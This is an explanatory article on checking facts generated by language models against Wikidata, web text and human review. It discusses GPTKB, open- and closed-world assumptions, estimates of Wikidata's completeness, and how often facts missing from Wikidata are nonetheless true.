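# Verifying model-generated facts against Wikidata and by hand: the limits of automatic fact verification

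## Generated facts, Wikidata and the ways of checking

A language model learns many facts about people, places, organisations and works during training, and it will state them on request without looking anything up. Such a statement is called a generated fact. Some generated facts are wrong, and researchers now collect them by the million, too many for anyone to read them all. Researchers therefore compare them with an existing source, usually the public database Wikidata or web pages, and have people check a small part by hand.

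### Triples, and how to get them out of a model

Generated facts are usually written as triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett) means that the American engineer Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts. The object can be another entity, such as Everett, or a literal, which is a plain value such as a date or a number. *Machine Knowledge*, a survey by Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), defines knowledge bases as "collections of machine-readable facts about the real world". A knowledge base can be drawn as a knowledge graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows, and in practice people use the two terms interchangeably. Some graphs also attach dates to a triple, as in the survey's example of Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds, valid from 1965 to 1977. A bare triple has no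 place for dates, so whoever checks it has to guess which period it refers to.

A fairly simple procedure can extract triples from a model. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a knowledge base called GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They started with a single name, Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for every fact it could give about him, as triples. Their prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject, 5 or 10 for an obscure one, and an empty list for an unknown one. The same model then picked out the named entities among the objects in its answer (such as MIT, but not a birth date), and each of these became the subject of a new request. The procedure reached MIT one step from Bush, Alan Turing after two steps and Kyoto after three. When the researchers stopped it at the tenth step, they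 had 101 million triples.

Whether the loop ends by itself depends on the model. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, limited the loop to narrow topics such as ancient Babylon. With GPT-4.1-mini, every run in their standard English set-up ran out of new names within about three hours. Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours, and most of its triples were invented.

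The raw output can also duplicate or conflate entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, point out that language models have no built-in representation of entities, only names for them. One president can therefore appear as both John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy, while Paris the city and Paris the Trojan prince can be treated as one entity. Their knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples and resolves such cases as it is being built.

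Sorting out names does not remove false facts, though. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) describe a web tool that lets anyone run the procedure on a topic of their choice, and they warn that it deliberately keeps false beliefs along with true ones. In one of their examples, GPT-6-Luna placed the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the base, but they are at the top. Finding that error requires a source other than the model.

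### What Wikidata is

A reference graph is a collection of triples used as the standard for such a check, and Wikidata is the obvious candidate. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012. Anyone can edit it, even without an account, and volunteers decide on its vocabulary as well as its data. Automated programs do much of the editing and often copy in whole databases. Wikidata had about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025 and more than 123 million entries in October 2026.

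These totals somewhat overstate Wikidata's usefulness as a general reference work. The Wikipedia editor Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, estimates that about a third of the items describe scholarly articles. The most common property, "cites work", accounts for more than 313 million statements, none of which can be used to check a fact such as a person's birthplace. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation also moved the article data to a separate query service, a split that it finalised in January 2026. A query to the main service about who wrote a particular paper can therefore return nothing even though Wikidata holds the answer.

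Each thing in Wikidata has a page called an item, with an identifier that begins with Q. Other databases use these identifiers to refer to Wikidata items. The *Vannevar Bush* page on micro-histories.ch, for example, gives Q299595 for Bush. The identifiers distinguish things with the same name, such as the singer Elvis Presley and the album *Elvis Presley*, which are separate items. Relations are called properties and have identifiers too, such as P19 for "place of birth". A program that queries Wikidata must use the right identifiers, and Langlais (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, still lists this among the difficulties of answering complex questions from the graph.

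A property together with a value makes a statement, and editors can add three things to it:

- qualifiers, which supply context, such as the year of a population figure;
- references, which point to the source of the claim;
- a rank, which is "normal" unless an editor changes it to "preferred" (for the current or best value) or "deprecated" (for a value known to be wrong).

Several values for one property are often all correct. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page gives the example of Barack Obama's two children. But values can also conflict, and Wikidata's designers meant to allow this. They wanted to collect claims published elsewhere, although references are optional. An entry for Rome therefore gives the population according to a particular office in a particular year, rather than trying to establish a "true" population.

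A match in Wikidata shows that somebody entered the same claim, perhaps with a source. This is decent evidence, but nobody has certified the claim as true. A careless lookup can even count a deprecated statement as confirmation, although editors have kept it in the graph as a known error. A claim that is missing from Wikidata may be true or false (the open-world assumption). Editors can state that a property has no value, for example that Australia has no land neighbours, but a missing value usually means only that nobody has entered one.

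### Three checks and three verdicts

The check that takes the least effort is a lookup in the reference graph. A program translates the subject, relation and object of a generated fact into the graph's identifiers and searches for the matching statement, which it can do for millions of facts. A generated fact with no match is called an absent fact.

Text covers more facts than any knowledge graph, so a second check compares the generated fact with passages from the web or an encyclopedia. A search engine finds the passages, and another language model, the judge, decides whether they support the fact. Hu and colleagues searched for the subject and object of each triple together and passed the snippets from the top five results to Llama-3.1-70B, which was to assess what the snippets implied without using what it had learned in training. This kind of check can fail in more ways than a lookup,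 because the search can return the wrong pages or the judge can misread a relevant passage.

People can do better than both. They can follow up a doubtful source, look for another, or work out what an oddly worded triple was supposed to mean. They also make mistakes and disagree with each other, but their main limitation is speed, so they only ever check a sample.

All three checks can end in the same three verdicts. A fact is *supported* if the evidence agrees with it, *contradicted* if the evidence is incompatible with it, and *undecided* otherwise. A lookup can contradict a fact only where the graph has a different value and the relation allows just one, as with a date of birth. A person can have several children, so finding a different child in the graph does not contradict the fact. Papers also use terms such as "unverifiable", "insufficient", "neutral" and "plausible" for undecided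 facts. Hu and colleagues, for example, put two grades, plausible and implausible, between "entailed" and "false". An undecided verdict, even one called "plausible", describes the evidence available to the check, and the fact itself may be well known or invented.

### Five facts about Vannevar Bush

Hu and colleagues compared GPTKB's 41 triples about Vannevar Bush with Wikidata and found that more than ten were missing from Wikidata. These included his affiliation with the US government, the number of his children, which the model had wrong by one, and the claim that he invented the concept of hypertext. The affiliation and the number of children are good test cases. Three more, his birthplace, his date of death and an award, come from GPTKB's *Vannevar Bush* page, which lists 54 statements.

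The birthplace is the easy fact to check. A lookup has to match GPTKB's "Everett, Massachusetts, USA" to the city of Everett and its "birthPlace" to Wikidata's P19. If it does, and Wikidata contains the statement, the fact is supported. Among text sources, the biographical record of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) also gives Everett. A judge with that record should also find the fact supported, and a person would have no reason to disagree.

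The checks give different results for the government affiliation. Wikidata has no statement about it, so the lookup leaves the fact undecided. But according to the AIP record, Bush chaired a research board of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1946 and 1947, and then its successor in the National Military Establishment. A judge should count that as support, and a person would mark the fact as true.

Wikidata also lacks the number of Bush's children, and here the generated fact is false. The lookup therefore gives the same result for this false fact as it did for a true one. Bush had two sons, Richard and John, and GPTKB's page now names them correctly. If the search finds a biography that mentions both, that biography contradicts the wrong number.

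GPTKB's page also credits Bush with the Enrico Fermi Award. Suppose the search finds a biography that lists his honours, including the Edison Medal and the Hoover Medal but not the Fermi Award. The biography does not support the fact, but it hardly contradicts it either, because such lists are often selective and biographers rarely mention prizes that someone did not win. A careful judge would return "undecided". A person could then look up the complete list of the award's recipients, and if Bush were not on it, the fact would be false.

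The date of death shows that even a clear verdict depends on the source. GPTKB has 28 June 1974, the commonly cited date, but the AIP record has 30 June. A judge that reads its source correctly will return "contradicted" if given only the AIP record and "supported" if given a biography with the usual date. Somebody has to look for better evidence, perhaps a newspaper notice from that week, and decide between the sources.

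"Not found", "not supported" and "false" are different results. The government affiliation was not found in one graph, and the Fermi Award was not supported by one text. The stated number of children is false, and would be false even if Wikidata and every biography agreed with it. A study that counts facts as errors because they are absent from Wikidata confuses what Wikidata contains with what is true of Vannevar Bush.

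### Measuring the facts and measuring the check

Two of the standard measures describe the generated facts. Let *N* be the number of generated facts and *T* the number of them that are true, and let *U* be the number of true facts that a complete collection on the same topic would contain. Then:

- accuracy = *T* / *N*, the share of generated facts that are true, which many papers call precision;
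- recall = *T* / *U*, the share of the true facts on the topic that the model has produced.

A model that correctly stated Bush's birthplace and nothing else about him would have perfect accuracy and almost no recall. Recall is harder to measure than accuracy because almost no topic has a complete list of its facts. In practice, recall figures depend on which list the researchers chose.

The other two measures describe the check. Let *D* be the number of facts on which it reaches a verdict of supported or contradicted, and *K* the number of those verdicts that are right. A verdict of supported is right if the fact is true, and a verdict of contradicted is right if it is false. Then:

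- coverage = *D* / *N*, the share of generated facts that the check decides;
- reliability = *K* / *D*, the share of its decisions that are right.

By this definition, the judge with the AIP record makes an error if Bush died on 28 June, even though it read the record correctly.

An invented example may help to distinguish the four measures. A model generates 1,000 facts on a topic with 7,000 true facts in all, and 700 of the generated facts are true. Its accuracy is 70% and its recall is 10%. A check supports 300 of the generated facts, contradicts 50 and leaves 650 undecided, so its coverage is 35%. If 290 of the supported facts are true and 46 of the contradicted ones are false, then 336 of the 350 verdicts are right, and the check's reliability is 96%.

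This check is very reliable, yet it has supported only 30% of the facts when 70% are true. Of the 650 undecided facts, 406 are true. That number can't be estimated from the check's output alone, so someone has to examine the undecided facts.

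## Why a fact missing from Wikidata may still be true

A lookup leaves many facts undecided because Wikidata doesn't contain them. A study can treat every missing fact as false, treat none of them as false, or look for parts of Wikidata that seem complete and treat only the facts missing there as false.

### Rules for interpreting a gap

Defining these options exactly requires something to measure the graph against. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use an imaginary ideal knowledge base, which contains every true statement on the topic. If K is the real graph and K* the ideal one, the rules are:

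- closed-world assumption: a triple that is not in K is not in K* either, so every absent fact is false;
- open-world assumption: a triple that is not in K may or may not be in K*, so every absent fact has unknown truth;
- partial-completeness assumption: if K has at least one object for a given subject and relation, it has all of them. An absent fact is then false if the graph has some other value in that place, and has unknown truth if the place is empty.

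The closed-world assumption suits a company's staff database, because anyone who isn't listed doesn't work for the company. Most large public graphs, including Wikidata, use the open-world assumption.

Partial completeness is a compromise that arose from a practical need. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) presented a program that learns rules from a knowledge graph, such as "a mother's husband is usually the child's father". The program needed counterexamples to tell good rules from bad ones, but knowledge graphs contain almost no false statements. The researchers therefore treated a prediction as wrong if the graph already had a different value for the same subject and property.

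Google used the same rule under another name, the local closed-world assumption, for a knowledge base of 1.6 billion triples that its programs had extracted from web pages. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, compared these triples with Freebase, then the largest open knowledge graph. They write O(s, p) for the set of objects that Freebase has for subject s and relation p, and they label a candidate triple (s, p, o) as follows:

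- if o is in O(s, p), the triple is true;
- if O(s, p) has members but o is not among them, the triple is false;
- if O(s, p) is empty, the triple gets no label and drops out of the evaluation.

Some facts are awkward for these rules because a model's answer can differ from the graph's and still be true. The graph may give Marie Curie's citizenship as Polish while the model generates French, but she held both, as well as Russian citizenship. The graph may list one of Barack Obama's daughters while the model names the other. It may have Larry Page as Google's chief executive, which was right in 2014, while the model gives Eric Schmidt, who had the job from 2001 to 2011. The graph may also have only the year of Curie's birth, 1867, while the model gives the full date, 7 November 1867.

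All four generated facts are true, at least for some period. The closed-world assumption and partial completeness both classify all four as false. The open-world assumption leaves them undecided, which avoids that mistake but isn't much help, because it also can't settle the claim that Curie was Australian.

Under partial completeness, adding a correct value to the graph can make the verdicts worse until the list of values is complete. If the graph had no citizenship for Curie, the rule would leave "French" undecided. Once an editor correctly adds "Polish", the rule wrongly counts "French" as an error.

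In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) accept the rule for functional relations such as birthplace, which allow only one object per subject, but reject it for relations that can have several values, such as the films an actor starred in. The restriction is sensible, although the birth date shows that a functional relation can still cause problems.

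Another compromise, proposed in *Start from Zero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is to look at the pair of entities instead of the subject and relation. If the graph already links two entities by one relation, the rule treats any other relation between them as false, unless the two relations usually occur together (for at least 80% of the pairs that have one of them). The rule would therefore allow "father" and "parent" for the same pair. But if a graph recorded that someone was born in Boston and the model correctly added that the person died there, the rule would probably treat the added fact as false.

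### The argument from "absent" to "false"

Studies that count absent facts as errors rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The lookup did not find the fact in Wikidata.
2. If Wikidata contained the fact, the lookup would have found it.
3. If the fact were true, Wikidata would contain it.

A fact must be false if Wikidata contains all true facts, the lookup would find any existing statement of the fact, and the lookup finds nothing. The lookup's output establishes the third condition. The second is less certain, because programs often mismatch names and relations. The first is wrong for large parts of the graph, so even a perfect lookup that finds nothing wouldn't show that the fact is false.

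Everyone has a birthplace, but Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found no birthplace statement for 63.86% of the 6.5 million people in an extract from August 2026. If a model stated everyone's birthplace correctly, the closed-world assumption would still count its answers for those 63.86% as errors. Wikidata recorded a citizenship for only 38.26% of the people and an ethnic group for 1.20%. Even gender was missing for a fifth.

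These gaps are not closing quickly. In *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) found that 36% of people in a December 2015 copy of Wikidata had a birthplace listed, the same share as in Kronk's extract more than ten years later. The two samples may not be fully comparable, but one plausible reason the share has not risen is that editors and programs keep adding people without entering much else about them.

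Some gaps in Wikidata would remain even with more effort, because editors and programs copy from incomplete sources and some records exist only on paper. Razniewski and colleagues also point out that completeness isn't always the aim, since nobody wants a general knowledge base to list every American citizen. A language model has no such editorial policy, so its output will include facts that Wikidata's editors would never have entered.

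The gaps are also not random. Kronk tested the hypothesis that values were missing independently of everything else about a person and rejected it for every property examined. People from Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of citizenship statements but 14% of the world's population. A true fact about a Nigerian official is therefore probably more likely to be missing than one about a Norwegian official.

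### How much absence tells us

A fact missing from Wikidata may be true, but its absence can still be evidence against it. The strength of this evidence depends on three quantities: the share p of generated facts that are true, the chance c that a true generated fact is found in Wikidata, and the chance e that a false one is found there.

Out of N generated facts, pN are true, and the lookup misses a share 1 − c of these. The other (1 − p)N are false, and the lookup misses a share 1 − e of those. Dividing the absent true facts by all the absent facts gives

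P(true given absent) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

For example, a model might generate 900 true facts and 100 false ones, with none of the false ones in the graph (e = 0). If the graph contains 30% of the true facts (c = 0.3), the lookup finds 270 of them. The absent facts are the other 630 true ones and the 100 false ones, so about 86% are true. If c = 0.95, the lookup finds 855 true facts. The absent facts are then the other 45 true ones and the 100 false ones, so only about 31% are true.

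The same calculation for other values, still with e = 0, gives these shares of true facts among the absent ones:

| Chance that a true fact is in the graph (c) | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 62% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 31% |

Before the lookup, the odds that a fact is true are p to 1 − p, or 9 to 1 in the example. Finding that the fact is missing from Wikidata multiplies these odds by (1 − c)/(1 − e). With c = 0.3 the factor is 0.7, which lowers the odds to 6.3 to 1, so the fact is still probably true. With c = 0.95 the factor is 0.05, which lowers the odds to 0.45 to 1, so the fact is probably false. If Wikidata has no property for the relation, c and e are both zero, the factor is 1, and the odds don't change.

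When e = 0, an absent fact is more likely true than false as long as c is below (2p − 1)/p. If the model is 90% accurate, this threshold is about 0.89, so an absent fact is probably false only when the graph holds more than about 89% of the true facts that the model produces.

In practice e won't be exactly zero, because an editor may have entered the same mistake that the model made, or the program may match a deprecated statement. This has little effect on the result for absent facts. Raising e to 0.05 in the first example moves it from 86% to 87%. A nonzero e has more effect on how far we can trust the facts that the lookup did find.

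A study that scores absent facts as false will report an accuracy of pc + (1 − p)e. In the first example this is 27%, for a model that is right 90% of the time. Such a study can also rank models wrongly. Suppose one model is 80% accurate and mostly covers famous people, with c = 0.6, while another is 90% accurate and covers obscure ones, with c = 0.3. The study would report 48% for the first and 27% for the second.

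True answers absent from the reference data have been marked wrong in a neighbouring field, the evaluation of programs that predict missing facts in a graph. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) trained one such program, BetaE, on an extract from Freebase and asked it which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The official answers were swimming and sailing. BetaE ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above both, so each official answer came fifth, not counting the other. The usual score averages 1/rank over the official answers, so BetaE got 20%.

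But the four sports at the top were also part of those Olympics, and Freebase didn't list them. When the researchers added the missing answers found among BetaE's first 30 predictions, the score rose to 82%. They also showed mathematically that when answers are missing, a stronger program can score lower than a weaker one because it ranks more true but unlisted answers above the listed ones. BetaE is not a language model, but the fault was in the answer list, so it would also affect a language model scored against that list.

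The value of c depends on which facts a particular model generated, and these aren't a random sample of all true facts. Well-documented subjects have fuller entries. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues found that Wikidata had 90% of birthplaces for the 5% of entities with the most facts, compared with 36% overall. A model that mostly writes about well-known people will therefore have a much higher c for birthplaces than Kronk's figures suggest. Fame helps less with other relations. Wikidata had the father of only 16% of the same well-documented group.

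The chance can even depend on the value itself. Among the 15,240 people in Kronk's extract with a stated sexual orientation, about three-quarters are not heterosexual, compared with roughly 12% in the surveys Kronk used as a baseline. Editors rarely record what they think readers will assume. For this property, c is therefore far lower for the most common value than for the others, so an average would not be accurate for either.

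### Estimating how complete Wikidata is

Using the formula requires at least a rough value for c, preferably one for each relation. For a property that everyone must have, completeness is the share of people with a recorded value, which is how we know it for birthplaces. This method doesn't work for children, spouses or awards, because a missing value might mean that the person had none.

Razniewski and colleagues call a graph *complete* for a subject and relation only if it contains every true value, and use *recall* for the share of true values it contains. If Curie received 37 awards and a graph has two of them, the graph is incomplete and its recall is 2/37, or about 5%. The c in the formula is a kind of recall. Published figures often give the share of complete lists instead, which can be much lower than recall because a list with four out of five children counts as incomplete.

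Counts can reveal that a graph is missing facts. Some graphs state how many children a person has or how many episodes a series has, so a checker can compare that total with the number of values listed. Counts can also come from text. Razniewski and colleagues report a project that used hand-written patterns to extract the number of children for 86,200 people in Wikidata, and more than 90% of the extracted numbers were correct. Only 2.65% of these people had a complete list of children in Wikidata.

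Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues got a very different figure for the same relation. For each relation they studied this way, they picked 200 entities at random and paid three people per case to look for further values on the first four web pages a search returned. They kept only the 55% of cases where all three agreed. By this test, Wikidata was complete on children for 54% of people, on spouses for 40% and on places of education for 82%.

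The 54% and 2.65% figures describe different groups of people. A text that gives a number of children is usually about someone who had some, while a random sample includes many people without children, for whom an empty list is correct. The sample also includes people with almost no information online, whose lists the workers would have marked as complete because they found nothing to add. So 54% is probably too high, and 2.65% is the better guide for generated facts of the form "X had a child called Y".

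Wikidata's editors can state that an item has "no value" for a property. These statements are the most useful signal where they exist, because they contradict any value a model generates for that property. But Razniewski and colleagues counted only 20,600 of them in Wikidata as of 2023, when it had more than 100 million items.

Statistical predictors try to fill in for the missing statements. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues adapted the AMIE program to learn rules about completeness from their crowd-sourced examples. One rule it learned is that if someone has a date of death but no place of death, the entry for place of death is incomplete. Another is that a film with a producer in Wikidata usually has its director there too. When the rules predicted that an entry was complete, they were right in 100% of cases for birthplace, 96% for citizenship, 79% for children and only 38% for spouses.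 The researchers remark that guessing whether someone is married is close to impossible even for a human.

A different method estimates how many *entities* are missing, which matters because a fact about someone without a Wikidata item is bound to be absent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. The method applies a similar idea to edits. If most edits keep returning to the same items, there are probably few left to discover. Let D be the number of items Wikidata has in a class, n the number of them that editors touched in a given period, and f₁ the number they touched exactly once. The estimated size of the class is D / (1 − f₁/n). If Wikidata has 800 items and editors touched 500 of them, 100 only once, the estimate is 800/0.8 = 1,000 items, of which 200 are missing. Razniewski and colleagues report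 that estimators of this type approached the right number for five of the eight Wikidata classes tested.

Some tools that measure "completeness" don't estimate c. *SQuIREL* (2026) describes one called Recoin, which compares a Wikidata item with similar items. It finds the five most common properties that the item lacks and averages how often the similar items have them. If the average is 60%, the item counts as 40% complete. This helps editors decide what to add next. But Wikidata records an ethnic group for almost nobody, so Recoin would hardly lower an item's score for lacking one, even though a true generated fact about that person's ethnicity would be missing from Wikidata.

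Some relations have no right answer to estimate. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether walking also counts as one of his hobbies. Some languages are official only in parts of a country, or only in practice. A language model that can choose its own relations will produce many facts like these, and c is undefined for them, not merely unknown.

Decent figures exist for only a few relations, mostly about people. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a systematic review of research on Wikidata's gaps, concludes that understanding of their form, scale and causes is still limited. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore try a range of values for c and see whether the conclusion still holds.

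### When a different value refutes a fact

Where the graph holds a different value, the lookup may be able to do better than "undecided", and the local closed-world rule treats every such case as a contradiction. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues tested how often the assumption behind the rule holds in Wikidata. Where Wikidata had at least one value, the list was complete in the following share of cases:

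| Relation | Complete if at least one value is present |
|---|---|
| Place of birth, father, mother | 100% |
| Citizenship | 95% |
| Spouse | 88% |
| Place of education | 80% |
| Brother | 57% |
| Child | 15% |

The figures for birthplace and father are 100% because the researchers assumed that a person has only one of each and counted any entry with a value as complete. The figures don't show that the values are correct. By contrast, when Wikidata names one child of a person, the person usually has more, so a different name in the generated fact is almost no evidence that the fact is false.

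Even the 95% for citizenship is less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of people, while verification depends on how many of the generated facts that conflict with the graph are really false. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people with one recorded citizenship each, 50 have a second. A model names an unrecorded citizenship for 60 people, correctly for 40 and wrongly for 20. The rule marks all 60 as false and is wrong about 40 of them, although its assumption holds for 95% of the people. With a better model, a larger share of these verdicts would be wrong, because the model would make fewer mistakes but still name the real second citizenships.

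Google's own tests gave a similar result. Dong and colleagues had human raters check a sample of triples covering ten relations, and compared the results with the rule's labels. The probability that the system gives a random true triple a higher score than a random false one was 0.959 with the rule's labels and 0.869 with the human ones. They considered the drop small enough to justify the rule indirectly. That seems a bit generous, since they discarded 305 triples that the raters couldn't decide on, and the measure doesn't show how many of the rule's "false" labels were wrong.

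One part of the system predicted facts purely from patterns in Freebase, and its score fell from 0.943 to 0.843. The score of the part that read web pages fell only from 0.872 to 0.852. Probably the first part had learned what Freebase tends to leave out, which raised its score under the rule's labels because they also came from Freebase.

*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015) gives more direct evidence from related work on web extractions. The researchers took 20 random triples that their method had given a probability of 1.0 but the rule had labelled false, and read the web pages behind them. Eight were extraction errors. Ten were correct, of which five were additional values that Freebase lacked, three were more specific than Freebase's value and two were more general. In one case Freebase was plainly wrong, and the researchers couldn't settle the last. The sample is small and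 includes only triples the system was sure about, so the share of correct ones would be lower among all conflicting triples. It still shows that the rule can reject a true triple when it adds a value or is more or less specific than Freebase's. Multi-valued relations are also the norm, accounting for 68% of all the triples in that project.

A different value in Wikidata refutes a generated fact if the relation allows only one value, the two values can't both be right, they refer to the same time, and the recorded value is correct. Checking each condition could help repair a rule that treats every different value as a refutation.

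When a relation can have several values, a lookup can reject a missing value only if there is evidence that the list is complete. For example, if a graph lists two children for Curie and also records that she had two in total, a third name is wrong. Without that total, the lookup can't determine whether the third name is correct.

For places and dates, the program has to check whether one value contains the other. Dong and colleagues accepted Hawaii as correct if Freebase had Honolulu as Obama's birthplace. If the graph has only Hawaii, it is compatible with Honolulu but doesn't confirm it, so the program should mark Honolulu as undecided. Likewise, a recorded birth year of 1867 refutes 1876, supports 1867 and leaves 7 November 1867 undecided.

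Because the holder of an office can change, checking a claim about who holds it requires dates in both the claim and Wikidata. Wikidata can record dates as qualifiers, but a bare triple such as (Google, chief executive, Eric Schmidt) has none. It is probably fairest to count the triple as supported if Schmidt ever held the post, and to acknowledge that this confirms only that he held it at some time, which may be a weaker claim than the model's output was meant to express.

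Some generated facts break a rule about the world, so they can be refuted without any recorded value. Nickel and colleagues give the examples of a person married to a thing and a human more than three metres tall. Such refutations are nearly certain, but they work only for absurd errors. Most false facts that a language model produces are possible, such as a birthplace that is a town but the wrong one.

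The remaining condition is that the recorded value is right. Sources can disagree about the value, as they do on Vannevar Bush's date of death. Nickel and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of Freebase's facts were correct. Suppose that a graph is this accurate, that the model is 90% accurate on the same relation, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 facts, only the graph will be right on 99, only the model will be right on 9, and both will be wrong on 1. When the two conflict, the generated fact is therefore false about 92% of the time. If the model is also 99% accurate, the graph is wrong in about half of the conflicts.

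## What checks of the missing facts have found

The formula for the share of true facts among those missing from Wikidata requires *c*, the chance that a true fact is in Wikidata, which is unknown for most relations. A more direct approach is to check the missing items on the web or by hand. The few projects that have done this got very different results, partly because they used different models and partly because some checked facts while others checked only whether an entity exists.

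### Filling Wikidata's gaps with GPT-3

In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to fill gaps in Wikidata, such as a missing developer for a piece of software. None of the generated facts were in Wikidata, so checking them by hand directly measures how often generated facts missing from Wikidata are true.

The researchers first tested GPT-3 on questions that Wikidata could already answer. They drew these at random from the whole of Wikidata, so many were about obscure subjects. They also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the best of the three models had an average precision of only 53%. To raise precision, they measured GPT-3's confidence by the probability it assigned to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. For each relation, they ranked the answers by confidence and chose a cut-off above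 which 75% to 95% of the answers were right. They did this only for GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide these probabilities for the other two models.

With these cut-offs, GPT-3 could add 27.2 million statements across the 16 relations that worked best. Crowd workers then checked 800 of the new statements, or 50 per relation, and could search the web while doing so. They rated each one as correct, likely, unknown, implausible or false, and the researchers counted "correct" and "likely" as true. Half of the 16 relations are shown here:

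| Relation | New statements | Rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a written work | 18.2 million | 92% |
| Language a person speaks | 4.1 million | 92% |
| Native language | 3.9 million | 82% |
| Citizenship | 231,000 | 82% |
| Named after | 105,000 | 64% |
| Country of origin | 66,000 | 30% |
| Owner | 25,000 | 24% |
| Capital | 107 | 14% |

Veseli and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90%, but this average weights each relation by its number of new statements, and the three language relations at the top of the table supply 96% of those statements. The unweighted average over the 16 relations is 74%.

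Many of the successful answers are also easy to guess. A work with an English title is usually in English, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3 often inferred a person's native language from their name. Their examples of new facts include Lalith Perera's Sri Lankan citizenship and Albrecht von Quadt's knowledge of German. A crowd worker who found nothing about either person could make the same guess and choose "likely", so the measured accuracy for such relations may be somewhat too high.

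GPT-3 was far less accurate on missing capitals, owners and countries of origin than the test on known facts had predicted. One plausible reason is that many things without a recorded capital or owner don't have one. All eight worked examples in the standard prompt came with an answer, so nothing in the prompt suggested that a question might have none. A prompt in which half the examples had the answer "Don't know" helped with some relations and hurt others. Ownership is also often hard to confirm, and "unknown" ratings counted as errors, which probably lowered the figure for owners. Whatever the reasons, a model's accuracy on facts already in Wikidata can be a poor guide to its accuracy on missing ones.

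The researchers were impressed by the scale and the price, which they put at $168,000 for all 27 million statements, but they didn't consider GPT-3 ready to complete Wikidata by itself. They cited an accuracy of over 95% for Yago, another large knowledge base, and reported that Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly because its accuracy was below 99%. GPT-3's answers also came without references, and nothing linked an ambiguous name to the right Wikidata item.

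### Do the missing entities exist?

The three large versions of GPTKB come from later models, which also selected the entities. For each version, the researchers checked whether the entities in a sample exist. For the first two, a program searched the web for each entity's name and passed the top five results to Llama-3.1-70B, which graded the entity as verifiable, plausible or unverifiable. The researchers also checked which entities were in Wikidata.

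In the second version, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, built from GPT-4.1, 43% of the entities were in Wikidata and 85.3% were verifiable. These two figures are enough to work out a minimum for the absent entities. Out of 1,000 entities, 430 are in Wikidata, 570 are absent and 853 are verifiable. Even if all 430 entities in Wikidata are verifiable, the other 423 verifiable ones must be among the 570 absent ones. At least 423/570, or about 74%, of the absent entities are therefore verifiable. In general, if V is the share of verifiable entities and W the share in Wikidata, the minimum is

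(V − W) / (1 − W).

The actual share is higher if the web search failed to confirm some entities that are in Wikidata. For example, if it confirmed only 95% of them, then 78% of the entities absent from Wikidata are verifiable.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that the 43% is an average over layers, where a layer is the set of entities first reached a given number of steps from Vannevar Bush. The average counts every layer equally. The deeper layers probably contain most of the entities, and a smaller share of those is in Wikidata, so the share for the whole knowledge base is probably below 43%. If it were 30%, with 85.3% still verifiable, the minimum would rise to 79%.

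Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, which was built from GPT-5.1, and found that 368 were not in Wikidata. They checked all 368 by hand and rated 90.5% as verifiable (333 entities), 4.9% as plausible (18) and 4.6% as unverifiable (17). In a separate hand-checked sample of 200 from the whole knowledge base, 96% were verifiable and 2% unverifiable.

| Version | Model | Absent from Wikidata | Verifiable, all entities | Verifiable, absent entities |
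|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 74% | at least 59% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 57% | 85.3% | at least 74% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 36.8% | 96% | 90.5% |

The third row also provides a rough test of the formula, which would have given a minimum of 89% for GPTKB 2.0. The figure from the hand check was only slightly higher, so nearly all the entities in Wikidata must have been verifiable too.

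In all three versions, it would have been wrong to treat most of the entities absent from Wikidata as invented. But an absent entity is a little more likely to be invented than one in Wikidata. For GPTKB 2.0, 4.6% of absent entities were unverifiable, against 2% of entities overall, though that 2% represents only four entities.

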